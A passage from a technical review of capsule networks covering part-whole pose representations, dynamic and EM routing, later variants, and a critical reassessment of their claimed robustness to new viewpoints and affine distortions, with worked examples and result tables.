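*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same rates in a newer test of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifting the image changed 6.2% of the model's answers, and 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer. Average accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points because most of the losses were offset by gains. Of about 28,000 shifted images, 694 went from a right answer to a wrong one and 618 went from wrong to right. Larger models in the same family were more accurate but no steadier. At least one shift, rotation, crop, rescaling or text overlay changed the answer on 37.6% of images for the 2-billion-parameter model, 47.6% for the 4-billion one and 39.7% for the 8-billion one.

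## How are capsules meant to represent parts, wholes and viewpoint?

A capsule network records orientation as a set of numbers, whereas group-equivariant networks keep track of it by applying each filter at a few fixed angles. A capsule is a group of neurons that together represent one visual entity, such as a nose. Their output indicates whether the entity is present and gives its properties, above all its pose, which is its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer. Geoffrey Hinton and several groups of colleagues developed the design from 2011 onwards. They wanted a network that could recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle by representing how its parts fit together, which is the same from every angle.

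### Hinton's case

The argument starts from human vision. Hinton (1979), in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, proposed that people divide a complex object into parts and give each part its own set of directions, such as top and front. In one demonstration, people imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and point to the remaining corners. There are six, but according to Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, people typically point to four, in a square halfway up, which would make the shape an octahedron. Their familiarity with cubes is limited to the usual top and bottom.

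The slides for *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, a talk by Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, also describe how people recognise a tilted letter R at once but mentally turn it upright before they can tell whether it is a mirror image. That makes sense if the brain stores a pose as several separate numbers, because mirror reversal depends on a combination of them. These demonstrations concern mental imagery, so they are indirect evidence about how people recognise photographs, and a machine might not need to work the same way.

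Pooling makes such a description harder to build because it discards position. In a Reddit Q&A excerpted in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster". In a longer transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he added that if the pools overlap enough, the pattern of active pools still reveals where a feature is, though he no longer thought this was the best way to represent a pose.

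The slides give two reasons why convolutional networks are "doomed". First, subsampling loses the precise distances between parts such as a nose and a mouth, which a network needs to tell one face from another. According to the slides, overlapping the pools weakens this objection. Second, convolutional networks can't extend what they have learned about an object's geometry to a radically new viewpoint.

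*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which introduced CapsNet, explains why this second problem is hard to solve with a convolutional network. The network could handle rotation, scaling and shear as it handles shifts, by repeating each filter, but the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten steps per dimension, two dimensions of shift need 100 copies of a filter, and the six dimensions of a full affine transformation need a million. The alternative is to collect a similarly enormous number of training images.

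### Why votes still agree from a new viewpoint

When a camera moves, most pixel values change in ways that depend on the object's shape, surface and lighting. Poses change much more simply. Computer graphics programs represent each pose as a matrix, and a change of viewpoint multiplies all these matrices by the same matrix.

Let $M_i$ be the pose of part $i$ relative to the viewer, and let $W_i$ be the fixed relation between that part and the whole. The part's vote, its prediction of the whole's pose, is

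$$V_i = M_iW_i .$$

If a mouth and a nose belong to the same face, their votes are equal, $M_1W_1=M_2W_2$. A change of viewpoint $T$ turns each pose $M_i$ into $TM_i$, and each vote becomes

$$(TM_i)W_i = T(M_iW_i)=TV_i .$$

Equal votes therefore stay equal, and unequal votes stay unequal as long as $T$ is invertible. The agreement is invariant, while the predicted pose is equivariant. $W_i$ does not depend on the viewpoint, so a network can store it as a learned weight. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning with Capsules* that the order of multiplication matters. If the vote were $W_iM_i$, the new viewpoint would give $W_iTM_i$, with $T$ between the two matrices instead of in front of them.

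For example, suppose the centre of a face lies 3 units above its mouth and 1 unit above its nose. An upright mouth at (4, 1) and an upright nose at (4, 3) both vote for a face centred at (4, 4). Rotating the picture 90 degrees anticlockwise around the origin moves the mouth to (−1, 4) and the nose to (−3, 4), and "above" now points left for both. With the same stored distances, 3 and 1, both parts now vote for a centre at (−4, 4), which is where the rotation moves the old centre.

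If the mouth had been at (6, 1), it would have voted for (6, 4), and the two votes would have disagreed both before and after the turn. A network that detects only whether the right parts are present may classify an image as a face even when the features are in the wrong places, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call the Picasso problem.

Agreement between votes is strong evidence because a pose has many dimensions. If each of six dimensions has ten equally likely values, two unrelated votes match in all six in about one in a million cases. But the argument assumes that the lowest capsules output real poses, which change from $M$ to $TM$ when the viewpoint changes. These capsules receive only pixels, so they have to learn to produce such poses.

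### Learning poses from pixels

*Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) showed one way to train the lowest capsules. An auto-encoder is a network that learns by reproducing its input. This one receives an image and a desired shift, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and learns to output the shifted image. Each capsule computes from the input image a position $(x,y)$ and a probability $p$ that its entity is present. The network adds the shift to the position, and the capsule uses the new position to draw its part of the output image, weighted by $p$.

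Training does not specify which entities the capsules should detect. The network can place the entities correctly only if $x$ and $y$ follow them as they move, because the shift enters the computation only through $x$ and $y$. Hinton and colleagues trained 30 capsules on MNIST digits with shifts of up to two pixels. They plotted one capsule's $x$ output when the digits moved by three pixels, and it changed by the right amount except near the limit of the capsule's range.

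For rotation, scaling and shear, each capsule outputs nine numbers that form a 3 × 3 matrix $A$, and the network multiplies it by the known transformation to get $TA$. In a preliminary 3D experiment with computer-generated stereo images of cars, the network produced new views of car models that were not in its training set. The paper shows example images for these harder cases but gives no error rates. The method also needs someone to supply the transformation, and it trains only the first level of capsules.

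Each capsule holds only one pose, so it can't represent two entities of the same kind in the same region. This limitation also applies to CapsNet. Hinton and colleagues called it a serious weakness, though they noted that human vision may have a similar one, since people find it hard to identify objects that are crowded together.

### CapsNet, layer by layer

CapsNet learns from class labels and requires no information about transformations. In the MNIST version, the input is a 28 × 28 image of a digit. The first layer is an ordinary convolution with 256 filters of 9 × 9 pixels, a stride of 1 and a ReLU.

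The second layer, which contains the primary capsules, is another 9 × 9 convolution. It has a stride of 2 and produces 256 values at each position of a 6 × 6 grid. At each position, CapsNet groups these values into 32 capsules of eight numbers, for a total of 1,152 capsules. The layer has no pooling, but its stride of 2 still leaves the values sensitive to one-pixel shifts.

The last layer has ten digit capsules, one per class, with 16 numbers each. For every primary capsule $i$ and digit capsule $j$, a learned transformation matrix $W_{ij}$ converts the primary capsule's output $u_i$ into a vote:

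$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i .$$

This layer has 11,520 matrices, with about 1.5 million weights in total. Each grid position has its own matrices, so the layer has to learn separately at each position how a stroke fits into a 7.

CapsNet's poses are vectors, so the $MW$ argument does not apply to them directly. Flattening $M$ into a vector turns multiplication by $W$ into multiplication by a larger matrix with a particular structure. Training could give $W_{ij}$ this structure, but nothing in CapsNet requires it.

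A capsule's vector has two jobs. Its direction describes the entity's properties, and its length stands for the probability that the entity is present. Lengths must therefore stay below 1, which the squashing function ensures:

$$v=\frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}.$$

The squashing function keeps the direction of the input $s$ and changes only its length. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.

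### Dynamic routing

Routing decides how strongly each part capsule feeds each whole capsule. CapsNet works this out afresh for every image, in these steps:

1. Set a score $b_{ij}$ to zero for every part $i$ and whole $j$.
2. For each part, apply a softmax to its scores over all the wholes. This gives weights $c_{ij}$ that add up to 1.
3. For each whole, add up the weighted votes, $s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\hat u_{j|i}$, and squash the sum to get $v_j$.
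4. Add the agreement $\hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$ to each score, then return to step 2.

The scalar product in step 4 is large when a vote points the same way as the whole's current output. Each part's weights across the wholes add up to 1, so a larger weight for one whole leaves less for the others. A transformer's attention layer instead applies the softmax across the inputs that one output might use.

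Take three parts and two wholes, A and B, with two-dimensional votes.

| | Vote for A | Vote for B | First weight towards A | Second weight towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Part 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Part 3 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, the sum for A is (2, 1), which squashes to about (0.745, 0.373). Because the votes of parts 1 and 2 for B cancel, the sum for B is (1, 0), which squashes to (0.5, 0).

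Part 1's agreement is $2\times0.745=1.49$ with A and 0 with B. The softmax gives it a weight of $e^{1.49}/(e^{1.49}+e^{0})\approx0.82$ towards A, and part 2 gets the same weight. Part 3's agreement is 0.745 with A and 1 with B, so its weight towards A falls to 0.44.

After three rounds, the weights towards A are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.29. The length of A's output has grown from 0.83 to 0.94, but B's has also grown, from 0.50 to 0.67, although only part 3 supports B. Dynamic routing depends on the length of the weighted sum, so one unopposed vote can make a whole look fairly likely.

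Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of routing. In a trained MNIST network, the scores were barely changing by the fifth round. More rounds also tended to make the network overfit, meaning it fitted its training images at the expense of new ones.

### Training CapsNet

CapsNet's margin loss requires the correct digit capsule to be long and the others short. For class $k$, with $T_k=1$ if the digit is present and 0 if not,

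$$L_k=T_k\max(0,\,0.9-\|v_k\|)^2+0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\|v_k\|-0.1)^2 .$$

If A is the correct class in the example, its length of 0.94 adds nothing to the loss. B's length of 0.67 adds $0.5\times(0.67-0.1)^2\approx0.16$, and training changes the network's weights to reduce that. The factor of 0.5 keeps the many absent classes from shrinking every capsule's length early in training. Since each class has its own loss, the loss allows an image to contain two different digits.

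A second loss encourages the capsules to keep information about the digit's appearance. During training, CapsNet sets every digit capsule except the correct one to zero. A small decoder network then reconstructs the input image from that capsule's 16 numbers, and the loss is the squared pixel error multiplied by 0.0005.

Sabour and colleagues also used the decoder to see what the numbers represent, by changing one at a time and looking at the redrawn digit. Some numbers controlled stroke thickness or slant, others the size of a loop. One of the 16 nearly always controlled the digit's width. So the capsules had learned interpretable properties, though not the matrix of position, orientation and size that the theory describes.

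The table gives test error in per cent. In MultiMNIST, each image contains two digits whose bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average.

| Network | MNIST | MultiMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 0.39 | 8.1 |
| CapsNet, 1 routing round, no reconstruction | 0.34 | – |
| CapsNet, 1 routing round, reconstruction | 0.29 | 7.5 |
| CapsNet, 3 routing rounds, no reconstruction | 0.35 | – |
| CapsNet, 3 routing rounds, reconstruction | 0.25 | 5.2 |

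On MNIST, three rounds of routing helped only in combination with reconstruction, and the best network made just 14 fewer errors than the worst on 10,000 images. On overlapping digits, going from one round to three removed almost a third of the errors, which is better evidence for routing. Routing should help with this task because once one digit accounts for a stroke, the stroke contributes less to rival digits.

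CapsNets had more difficulty with photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds, since capsules work best when they can account for everything in the image.

### EM routing

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) lists three faults in CapsNet. First, using length as a probability requires the squashing function, which leaves the routing steps with no sensible objective to minimise. Second, the cosine of the angle between two vectors barely distinguishes good agreement from very good agreement. Third, vector poses need large transformation matrices. A pose of 16 numbers needs 256 weights as a vector but only 16 as a 4 × 4 matrix.

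In the new design, each capsule $i$ has a 4 × 4 pose matrix $M_i$ and a separate activation $a_i$, which is the probability that its entity is present. Its vote for the pose of capsule $j$ is $V_{ij}=M_iW_{ij}$, the same product as in the viewpoint argument.

Routing becomes a search for clusters of votes. The network represents each whole as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over possible poses, with mean $\mu_j^h$ and variance $(\sigma_j^h)^2$ for each of the 16 pose entries $h$. It fits these Gaussians to the votes with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between two steps. The algorithm starts by dividing each part's assignment $R_{ij}$ equally among the wholes.

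The M-step keeps the assignments fixed and refits each Gaussian. It first multiplies each $R_{ij}$ by the part's activation $a_i$, so that absent parts don't count, and then computes

$$\mu_j^h=\frac{\sum_i R_{ij}V_{ij}^h}{\sum_i R_{ij}},\qquad (\sigma_j^h)^2=\frac{\sum_i R_{ij}(V_{ij}^h-\mu_j^h)^2}{\sum_i R_{ij}} .$$

It also sets the whole's activation. The rule compares the cost of describing the parts separately with the cost of describing them as members of one whole. A whole has a fixed cost of its own, but if the votes are close together, each part then needs only a short description of how its vote differs from the mean. The description cost of a vote is its negative log probability under the Gaussian. Added up over the assigned parts, the squared-distance terms come to a constant per part, because $\sigma^2$ is itself the average squared distance. Only $\ln\sigma$ still varies, which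 gives

$$a_j=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\lambda\Big(\beta_a-\sum_h(\beta_u+\ln\sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\Big)\Big).$$

The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network learns $\beta_a$ and $\beta_u$, while $\lambda$ rises on a fixed schedule. Halving the spread $\sigma$ lowers the cost by 0.69 per part and pose entry, no matter how tight the cluster already is. By contrast, halving an angle from 10 to 5 degrees raises its cosine only from 0.985 to 0.996.

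The E-step keeps the Gaussians fixed and reassigns the parts. With $p_j(V_{ij})$ for the probability density of part $i$'s vote under whole $j$,

$$R_{ij}=\frac{a_j\,p_j(V_{ij})}{\sum_k a_k\,p_k(V_{ik})} .$$

With the votes from the earlier example, $\beta_a=\beta_u=0$, $\lambda=1$ and all three parts fully active, the first M-step gives an activation of 0.54 for A and 0.34 for B, whose votes are more scattered. The E-step then assigns parts 1 and 2 to A with a weight of 0.82 each and divides part 3 almost equally between A and B. Dynamic routing gave the three parts weights of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.44 for A.

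In ordinary clustering, every Gaussian is fitted to the same data. In a capsule network, each whole has its own transformation matrices, so votes from the same parts can cluster tightly for a face but scatter for a car. Routing can't change these matrices, since it might otherwise shrink them all to zero, which would make every vote identical. The network learns the matrices from the classification loss, with gradients passing back through the routing rounds.

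Hinton and colleagues tested the components on the smallNORB photographs of toys. The error was 9.7% with one round of routing, 2.2% with two, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. Replacing the pose matrices with vectors raised the three-round error to 2.9%. Their convolutional baseline had an error of 5.2% and used 4.2 million weights, compared with the capsule network's 310,000. Both routing and the loss function mattered a great deal in the capsule network. The best result used a loss that directly widens the gap between the correct class and its rivals, and replacing it with the usual cross-entropy raised the error to 5.8%, worse than the baseline.

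In EM routing, if a whole is assigned only one vote, the variance of its Gaussian falls to zero and the likelihood becomes infinite. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe a later version, variational Bayes routing, that prevents this by placing priors on the Gaussians' parameters.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The algebra of $TMW$ is exact, but a trained capsule network may not satisfy its conditions. The learned matrices can hold any numbers, and neither CapsNet nor EM routing checks that they describe a real position or rotation. *Building Deep Equivariant Capsule Networks* (2019) notes that capsule networks are generally not provably equivariant.

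In *Group Equivariant Capsule Networks*, Lenssen, Fey and Libuschewski (2018) identified two problems. First, routing averages poses as if they were ordinary vectors. Averaging an unrotated pose matrix with one rotated by 90 degrees gives a matrix that rotates the object by 45 degrees but also shrinks it by about 30%, so the result is no longer a pure rotation. Second, convolutional capsule layers attach a transformation matrix to each position in a small window. If the image rotates by 90 degrees, the parts in a 2 × 2 window move to different cells and their poses are multiplied by the wrong matrices, so votes that agreed before the rotation can disagree after it.

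Their remedy restricts poses to a mathematical group, such as rotations. When the input poses rotate, their average rotates with them and the distances between them stay the same. The method also rotates the window to match the average pose of the parts inside it. They proved that the output poses are then equivariant and the activations invariant. But the proof starts from the poses that enter the layer, so the first layer must still extract them correctly from pixels.

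Hinton (2021) criticised the use of a separate capsule for each type of part. A car headlight and an eye can look alike. If one capsule represents both, it doesn't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network can't share what they have in common. Hinton also acknowledged that capsules had not scaled well to large datasets and proposed a different design, GLOM.

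### Wholes that predict their parts

In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction, so that wholes predict the poses of parts. If $O$ is the pose of an object relative to the viewer and $P$ is the pose of a part relative to the object, the predicted part pose is $OP$. A change of viewpoint $T$ turns this into $TOP$, so the same algebra applies.

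The network trains without labels, in two stages. In the first, an encoder finds parts and their poses, and a decoder rebuilds the image by moving, rotating and stretching small learned templates. On MNIST, the templates look like pen strokes. In the second stage, another encoder takes all the parts together as input and proposes a few objects, each of which predicts the part poses. The network models each part's pose as a mixture of these predictions, and training raises the probability of the poses that the first stage found. The encoder proposes objects in a single pass, so the network needs no routing rounds.

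A simplified version received only points from squares and triangles of random size, position and orientation, and had to group the points that belonged to the same shape. It assigned fewer than 4% of them wrongly, compared with 26% for the best network with the same encoder but no built-in geometry. This supports building in part-whole geometry, at least when the parts are given.

Accuracy on real images depended on the dataset. Kosiorek and colleagues grouped MNIST images by which object capsules were active and matched each group to a digit, which gave 98.7% accuracy. The same procedure reached only 25.0% on CIFAR-10. They suggested that fixed templates can't represent photographs well enough, and that the model has no way to handle backgrounds.

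### Routing without agreement

Iterative routing is slow, and it assumes that good votes form neat clusters, which noisy images may prevent. Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, dropped agreement altogether. Each part capsule has a small routing network of its own, a single weight matrix $W_i^{\text{route}}$, which computes the weights from that part's pose $u_i$ alone:

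$$c_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_i^{\text{route}}u_i)_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\sum_i c_{ij}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

The whole's pose is still a weighted average of votes, but the spread of the votes no longer affects the whole's activation. Hahn and colleagues compare this to a mixture of experts, a design in which specialised subnetworks contribute different amounts for different inputs. In their view, averaging many specialised capsules makes the output steadier even without a search for clusters.

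They compared the methods by adding two capsule layers to ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and testing it on CIFAR-10.

| Final layers | Error (%) | Operations (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no capsules | 7.94 | 41 |
| Dynamic routing | 7.86 | 232 |
| EM routing | 12.52 | 174 |
| Self-routing | 7.86 | 140 |

Self-routing matched dynamic routing with 40% fewer operations, but neither was clearly more accurate than the original network, which needed far less computation. *Capsule Network Projectors are Equivariant and Invariant Learners* (2024) nonetheless uses self-routing for its efficiency.

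Self-routing also removes the original reason to expect capsules to tolerate new viewpoints. When a new viewpoint changes $M$ to $TM$, votes that agreed still agree, but the output of a routing network that processes each pose separately can change. A self-routing network may still cope well with a new viewpoint, but preserved agreement wouldn't be the reason.

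## Do capsule networks cope better with new viewpoints and distortions?

Capsule networks are known for handling distortions and new viewpoints because of two experiments, one on affNIST and one on smallNORB, in which they clearly beat ordinary convolutional networks. Later work traced most of the gap on affNIST to CapsNet's larger filters, and found that an ordinary network with global average pooling easily beats CapsNet. The smallNORB result has held up better, though nobody has repeated the experiment under fully fair conditions.

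### The founding tests

Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet and a convolutional network on MNIST digits placed at random on a black 40 × 40 canvas, then tested both on affNIST. The affNIST digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 45 degrees, stretched or shrunk by up to 20%, and shifted by up to eight pixels. Of these changes, the training images included only shifts and the natural slant of handwriting. CapsNet classified 79% of the test digits correctly, and the convolutional network 66%.

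Hinton and colleagues tested real changes of viewpoint. They trained on smallNORB photographs from six neighbouring azimuths (camera directions around the toy), which span 100 degrees, and tested on the other twelve. In a separate experiment, they trained on the three lowest camera heights and tested on the six higher ones. The test toys also did not appear in training. The table gives error in per cent.

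| Network | Familiar azimuths | New azimuths | Familiar elevations | New elevations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 3.7 | 20.0 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| Capsules with EM routing | 3.7 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

Hinton and colleagues stopped training the capsule network when its error on familiar views matched the baseline's. Suppose one network has an error of 2% on familiar views and 14% on new ones, and another has 4% and 16%. Both lose 12 points when the viewpoint changes, so the first may make fewer mistakes on new views only because it is a better classifier overall. Matching the networks' errors on familiar views rules out this explanation. Sabour and colleagues did the same for their affNIST test, where they stopped training CapsNet at 99.23% accuracy on undistorted digits, against 99.22% for the network they compared it with.

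The drawback of matching is that it compares a fully trained network with a partly trained CapsNet. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, found that CapsNet overfits to the training viewpoints as training continues, which they attribute to routing weights moving towards 0 or 1. Early stopping may therefore favour CapsNet.

### What made the difference on affNIST

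Gu and Tresp removed routing by giving every vote the same fixed weight. This raised CapsNet's score on affNIST from 79% to 81.8% at matched clean accuracy. They argue that routing is unnecessary because training can absorb a weight $c_{ij}$ into the transformation matrix $W_{ij}$. But training can do this only if the weight is the same for every image, and routing computes new weights for each one, so their experiment is stronger evidence than this argument.

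Gu and Tresp then made all primary capsules share one matrix per class. In CapsNet, each grid position has its own matrices, so a matrix learns only from strokes that appear at its position during training. Rotating a digit can move a stroke to a position where nothing like it appeared before, and the matrix there may produce a meaningless vote. Without routing, the version with shared matrices scored 93.2%.

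Sharing the matrices also turns the last layer into something familiar. With ten classes, each vote has a weight of 1/10, and the total input to class $j$ is

$$s_j=\sum_i \tfrac{1}{10}W_ju_i=\tfrac{1}{10}W_j\sum_i u_i .$$

The network can therefore sum the primary capsules over the whole image before applying the matrix, which is the same as global average pooling apart from a constant factor.

If pooling accounts for the improvement, a network with pooling but no capsules should do just as well. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested this in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, using a network made of CapsNet's two convolutional layers, global average pooling and a single output layer. The table compares affNIST accuracy when all the networks score about 99.22% on undistorted digits.

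| Network | Weights (millions) | affNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected layers | 35.4 | 66 |
| CapsNet | 13.5 | 79 |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 | 81.81 |
| CapsNet with shared matrices | 7.5 | 89.03 |
| CapsNet with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 | 93.21 |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 5.3 | 94.11 |

The baseline in the original CapsNet test ended in two fully connected layers. Like CapsNet's separate matrices, these layers have different weights for every position, so the test compared two networks with the same weakness.

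Gu and colleagues also changed one component at a time in the simplified capsule network, which has shared matrices and no routing. They trained these networks without early stopping and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Change to the simplified network | MNIST accuracy (%) | affNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.29 | 93.55 |
| Add dynamic routing | 99.21 | 90.07 |
| Use separate matrices | 98.98 | 80.49 |
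| Remove the squashing function | 97.93 | 80.42 |
| Remove reconstruction | 99.39 | 93.49 |
| Reconstruct from all capsules, not just the correct one | 99.43 | 95.09 |
| Replace the margin loss with cross-entropy | 99.27 | 94.67 |

Accuracy varied by up to 1.5 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Routing lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and using separate matrices lowered it by 13. Removing the squashing function was equally harmful, but it also lowered accuracy on the training images, because the network then had to produce vector lengths close to exact targets. This suggests a general training problem more than a specific weakness on distorted digits.

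Filter size explains most of CapsNet's lead over the original baseline. CapsNet used 9 × 9 pixel filters, while the baseline used 5 × 5. When Gu and colleagues gave CapsNet 5 × 5 filters, it scored 70.3% on affNIST against the baseline's 66.1%, so its lead shrank from 13 points to about four. With 3 × 3 filters in both networks, CapsNet scored 61.4%, below the baseline's 64.6%. CapsNet's clean accuracy with 5 × 5 filters was one point lower than the baseline's, so the 5 × 5 comparison may understate CapsNet's robustness.

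Larger filters also improved the pooling network's score, from 86.6% with 3 × 3 filters to 94.1% with 9 × 9, though 11 × 11 filters reduced it to 90.6%. With two layers of 9 × 9 filters, each unit in the second layer responds to a region of 17 × 17 pixels, which is most of a digit, compared with only 5 × 5 pixels for two layers of 3 × 3 filters. A unit with the larger region can detect how the digit's strokes fit together before pooling discards their positions.

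Pooling did not help with every task. On images of two overlapping digits, the pooling network did much worse than CapsNet because it merged features from both digits. Removing routing lowered CapsNet's accuracy on this task from 93.3% to 90.1%, and replacing its separate matrices with shared ones lowered it to 86.4%. (Gu and Tresp had earlier found no loss from removing routing, with 95.5% against 95%.) A convolutional network with large filters and fully connected layers still beat CapsNet's best score, by 97.1% to 95.2%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat CapsNet on all their tasks.

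Their tests cover only CapsNet, and other capsule designs have scored higher on affNIST. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (2019) reports 98.1%, four points above the pooling network. The two results come from different training set-ups, so they don't show whether the capsules account for the difference.

### Repeating the viewpoint test

The smallNORB baseline has the same weakness as the affNIST baseline. Nearly all of its 4.2 million weights are in a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, which follows two convolutional layers. The EM-routing network shares its final matrices across positions and adds each capsule's coordinates to its vote to keep information about location. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of capsules and weight sharing.

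Several later capsule papers kept this baseline or compared their networks only with other capsule networks. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes*, *Quaternion Capsule Networks* (2020) and *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) each matched its network on familiar views. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) uses networks with only 27,000 to 37,000 weights.

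Three other experiments tried different networks without capsules.

- Duan, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Deep Autoencoding Regularization for Robust Image Classification*, rebuilt the 2018 baseline and trained it on shifted and stretched copies of the images. They then added a second training task, in which the network had to reconstruct each image from two separate codes, one for appearance and one for how to displace the pixels.
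- *PICASO* (2021) cut each image into 64 small squares and processed them with attention layers.
- Hahn and colleagues used a seven-layer convolutional network with average pooling and replaced only its final layers with capsules, so all their networks shared the same design up to that point.

The table gives error in per cent, converted from accuracy where necessary.

| Network | Capsules | New azimuths | New elevations |
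|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2018 | no | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| EM routing, 2018 | yes | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| Variational Bayes routing | yes | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Quaternion capsules | yes | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Cluster routing | yes | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| Small capsule networks, 2024 | yes | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Rebuilt baseline, distorted training images | no | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| The same with two-code reconstruction | no | 13.4 | 14.7 |
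| PICASO | no | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Seven layers, average pooling | no | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven layers, dynamic routing | yes | 20.3 | 16.4 |
| Seven layers, EM routing | yes | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Seven layers, self-routing | yes | 19.9 | 15.9 |

Duan and colleagues' network did as well as EM routing on new azimuths, though not on new elevations. Some of its success on new azimuths came from shifting and stretching the training images, which cut the rebuilt baseline's error on them from 18.7% to 15.2%. The rebuilt baseline was also 3.4 points worse than the original on new elevations. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the 2018 paper left out some training settings, such as the range of brightness changes. Small differences between papers are hard to interpret when the baseline varies this much.

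The experiment by Hahn and colleagues comes closest to a fair repeat of the original test. Capsules lowered the error on new azimuths by 1.4 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.5 in the original. They also lowered it on familiar azimuths, by 0.9 to 1.6 points, so much of the advantage on new azimuths may reflect better classification in general. The elevation test is more informative because the errors on familiar views were nearly equal, between 5.7% and 6.0%. On new elevations, the error was 1.8 points lower with self-routing than with average pooling, but only 0.2 points lower with EM routing.

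Self-routing did best on both tests even though it does not use agreement between votes, so Hahn and colleagues concluded that routing by agreement is not the only way to get this benefit.

However, their pooling network was weaker than the 2018 baseline. Its error on familiar azimuths was 8.5%, against 3.7% for the baseline, and it also did slightly worse on new azimuths. None of these experiments both uses a strong pooling network and matches the networks on familiar views. The best capsule results, especially the 7.5% for quaternion capsules, are still well ahead of every ordinary network in the table, so an advantage on new viewpoints is plausible, but it is unclear how much of it comes from capsules.

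### Deeper capsule networks and photographs

Marchisio and colleagues compared DeepCaps, a capsule network with many more layers than CapsNet, with ResNet-20. They trained the networks on ordinary images and tested them on affNIST and on their own distorted version of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | affNIST | Affine CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCaps, dynamic routing | 87.60 | 78.66 |
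| DeepCaps, no iterative routing | 87.72 | 79.86 |
| DeepCaps, self-routing | 88.15 | 77.37 |
| ResNet-20 | 96.39 | 75.84 |

ResNet-20 did better on digits, by almost nine points. This fits the results of Gu and colleagues, since ResNet-20 also uses average pooling. DeepCaps did better on photographs, by about three points. Marchisio and colleagues think that capsules preserve spatial relationships between features, and that this matters more in complex images.

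The set-up may also have favoured DeepCaps. Marchisio and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, following the usual procedure for DeepCaps. This version of ResNet-20 was designed for 32 × 32 images, and on the enlarged ones each filter covers only half as much of an object's width. The networks were not matched on clean accuracy either. A lead of three points under these conditions is weak evidence for capsules. (A third test used distorted traffic signs, but the paper gives two different scores for DeepCaps, 81.14% and 84.14%.)

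DeepCaps also did much better on all three distorted datasets than a convolutional network of the same depth. That network ended in a fully connected layer, so the comparison has the same problem as the founding tests. Iterative routing made little difference, as in the work of Gu and Tresp, and DeepCaps did slightly better without it on distorted photographs.

### Capsules that predict pose

Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether capsules represent pose. In *EquiCaps*, they trained a network without class labels on computer-generated views of 3D objects. An ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-18, processes each image and passes its features to a layer of self-routing capsules, each with an activation and a 4 × 4 pose matrix.

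During training, the network receives two views of the same object together with the rotation $R$ that relates them. One part of the loss requires the capsules' activations to be the same for both views. Another requires the pose matrices $Z$ and $Z'$ to satisfy

$$Z R\approx Z',$$

after scaling both sides to the same overall size. The network thus learns equivariance from an explicit training signal. Like the transforming auto-encoders of 2011, it needs someone to supply the transformation.

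Konstantinou and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small predictor on ResNet-18's output to estimate the rotation between two views. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. They used an existing dataset, 3DIEBench, in which objects rotate, and a new version, 3DIEBench-T, in which the objects also move. All the self-supervised methods in the table were trained for rotation alone or for general image changes, with no specific objective for movement.

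| Method | Classification, rotation only (%) | Rotation $R^2$ | Classification, with movement (%) | Rotation $R^2$, with movement | Movement $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the correct answers | 86.45 | 0.77 | 80.13 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| SimCLR + AugSelf, no capsules | 87.44 | 0.75 | 80.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| SIE, no capsules | 82.94 | 0.73 | 75.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
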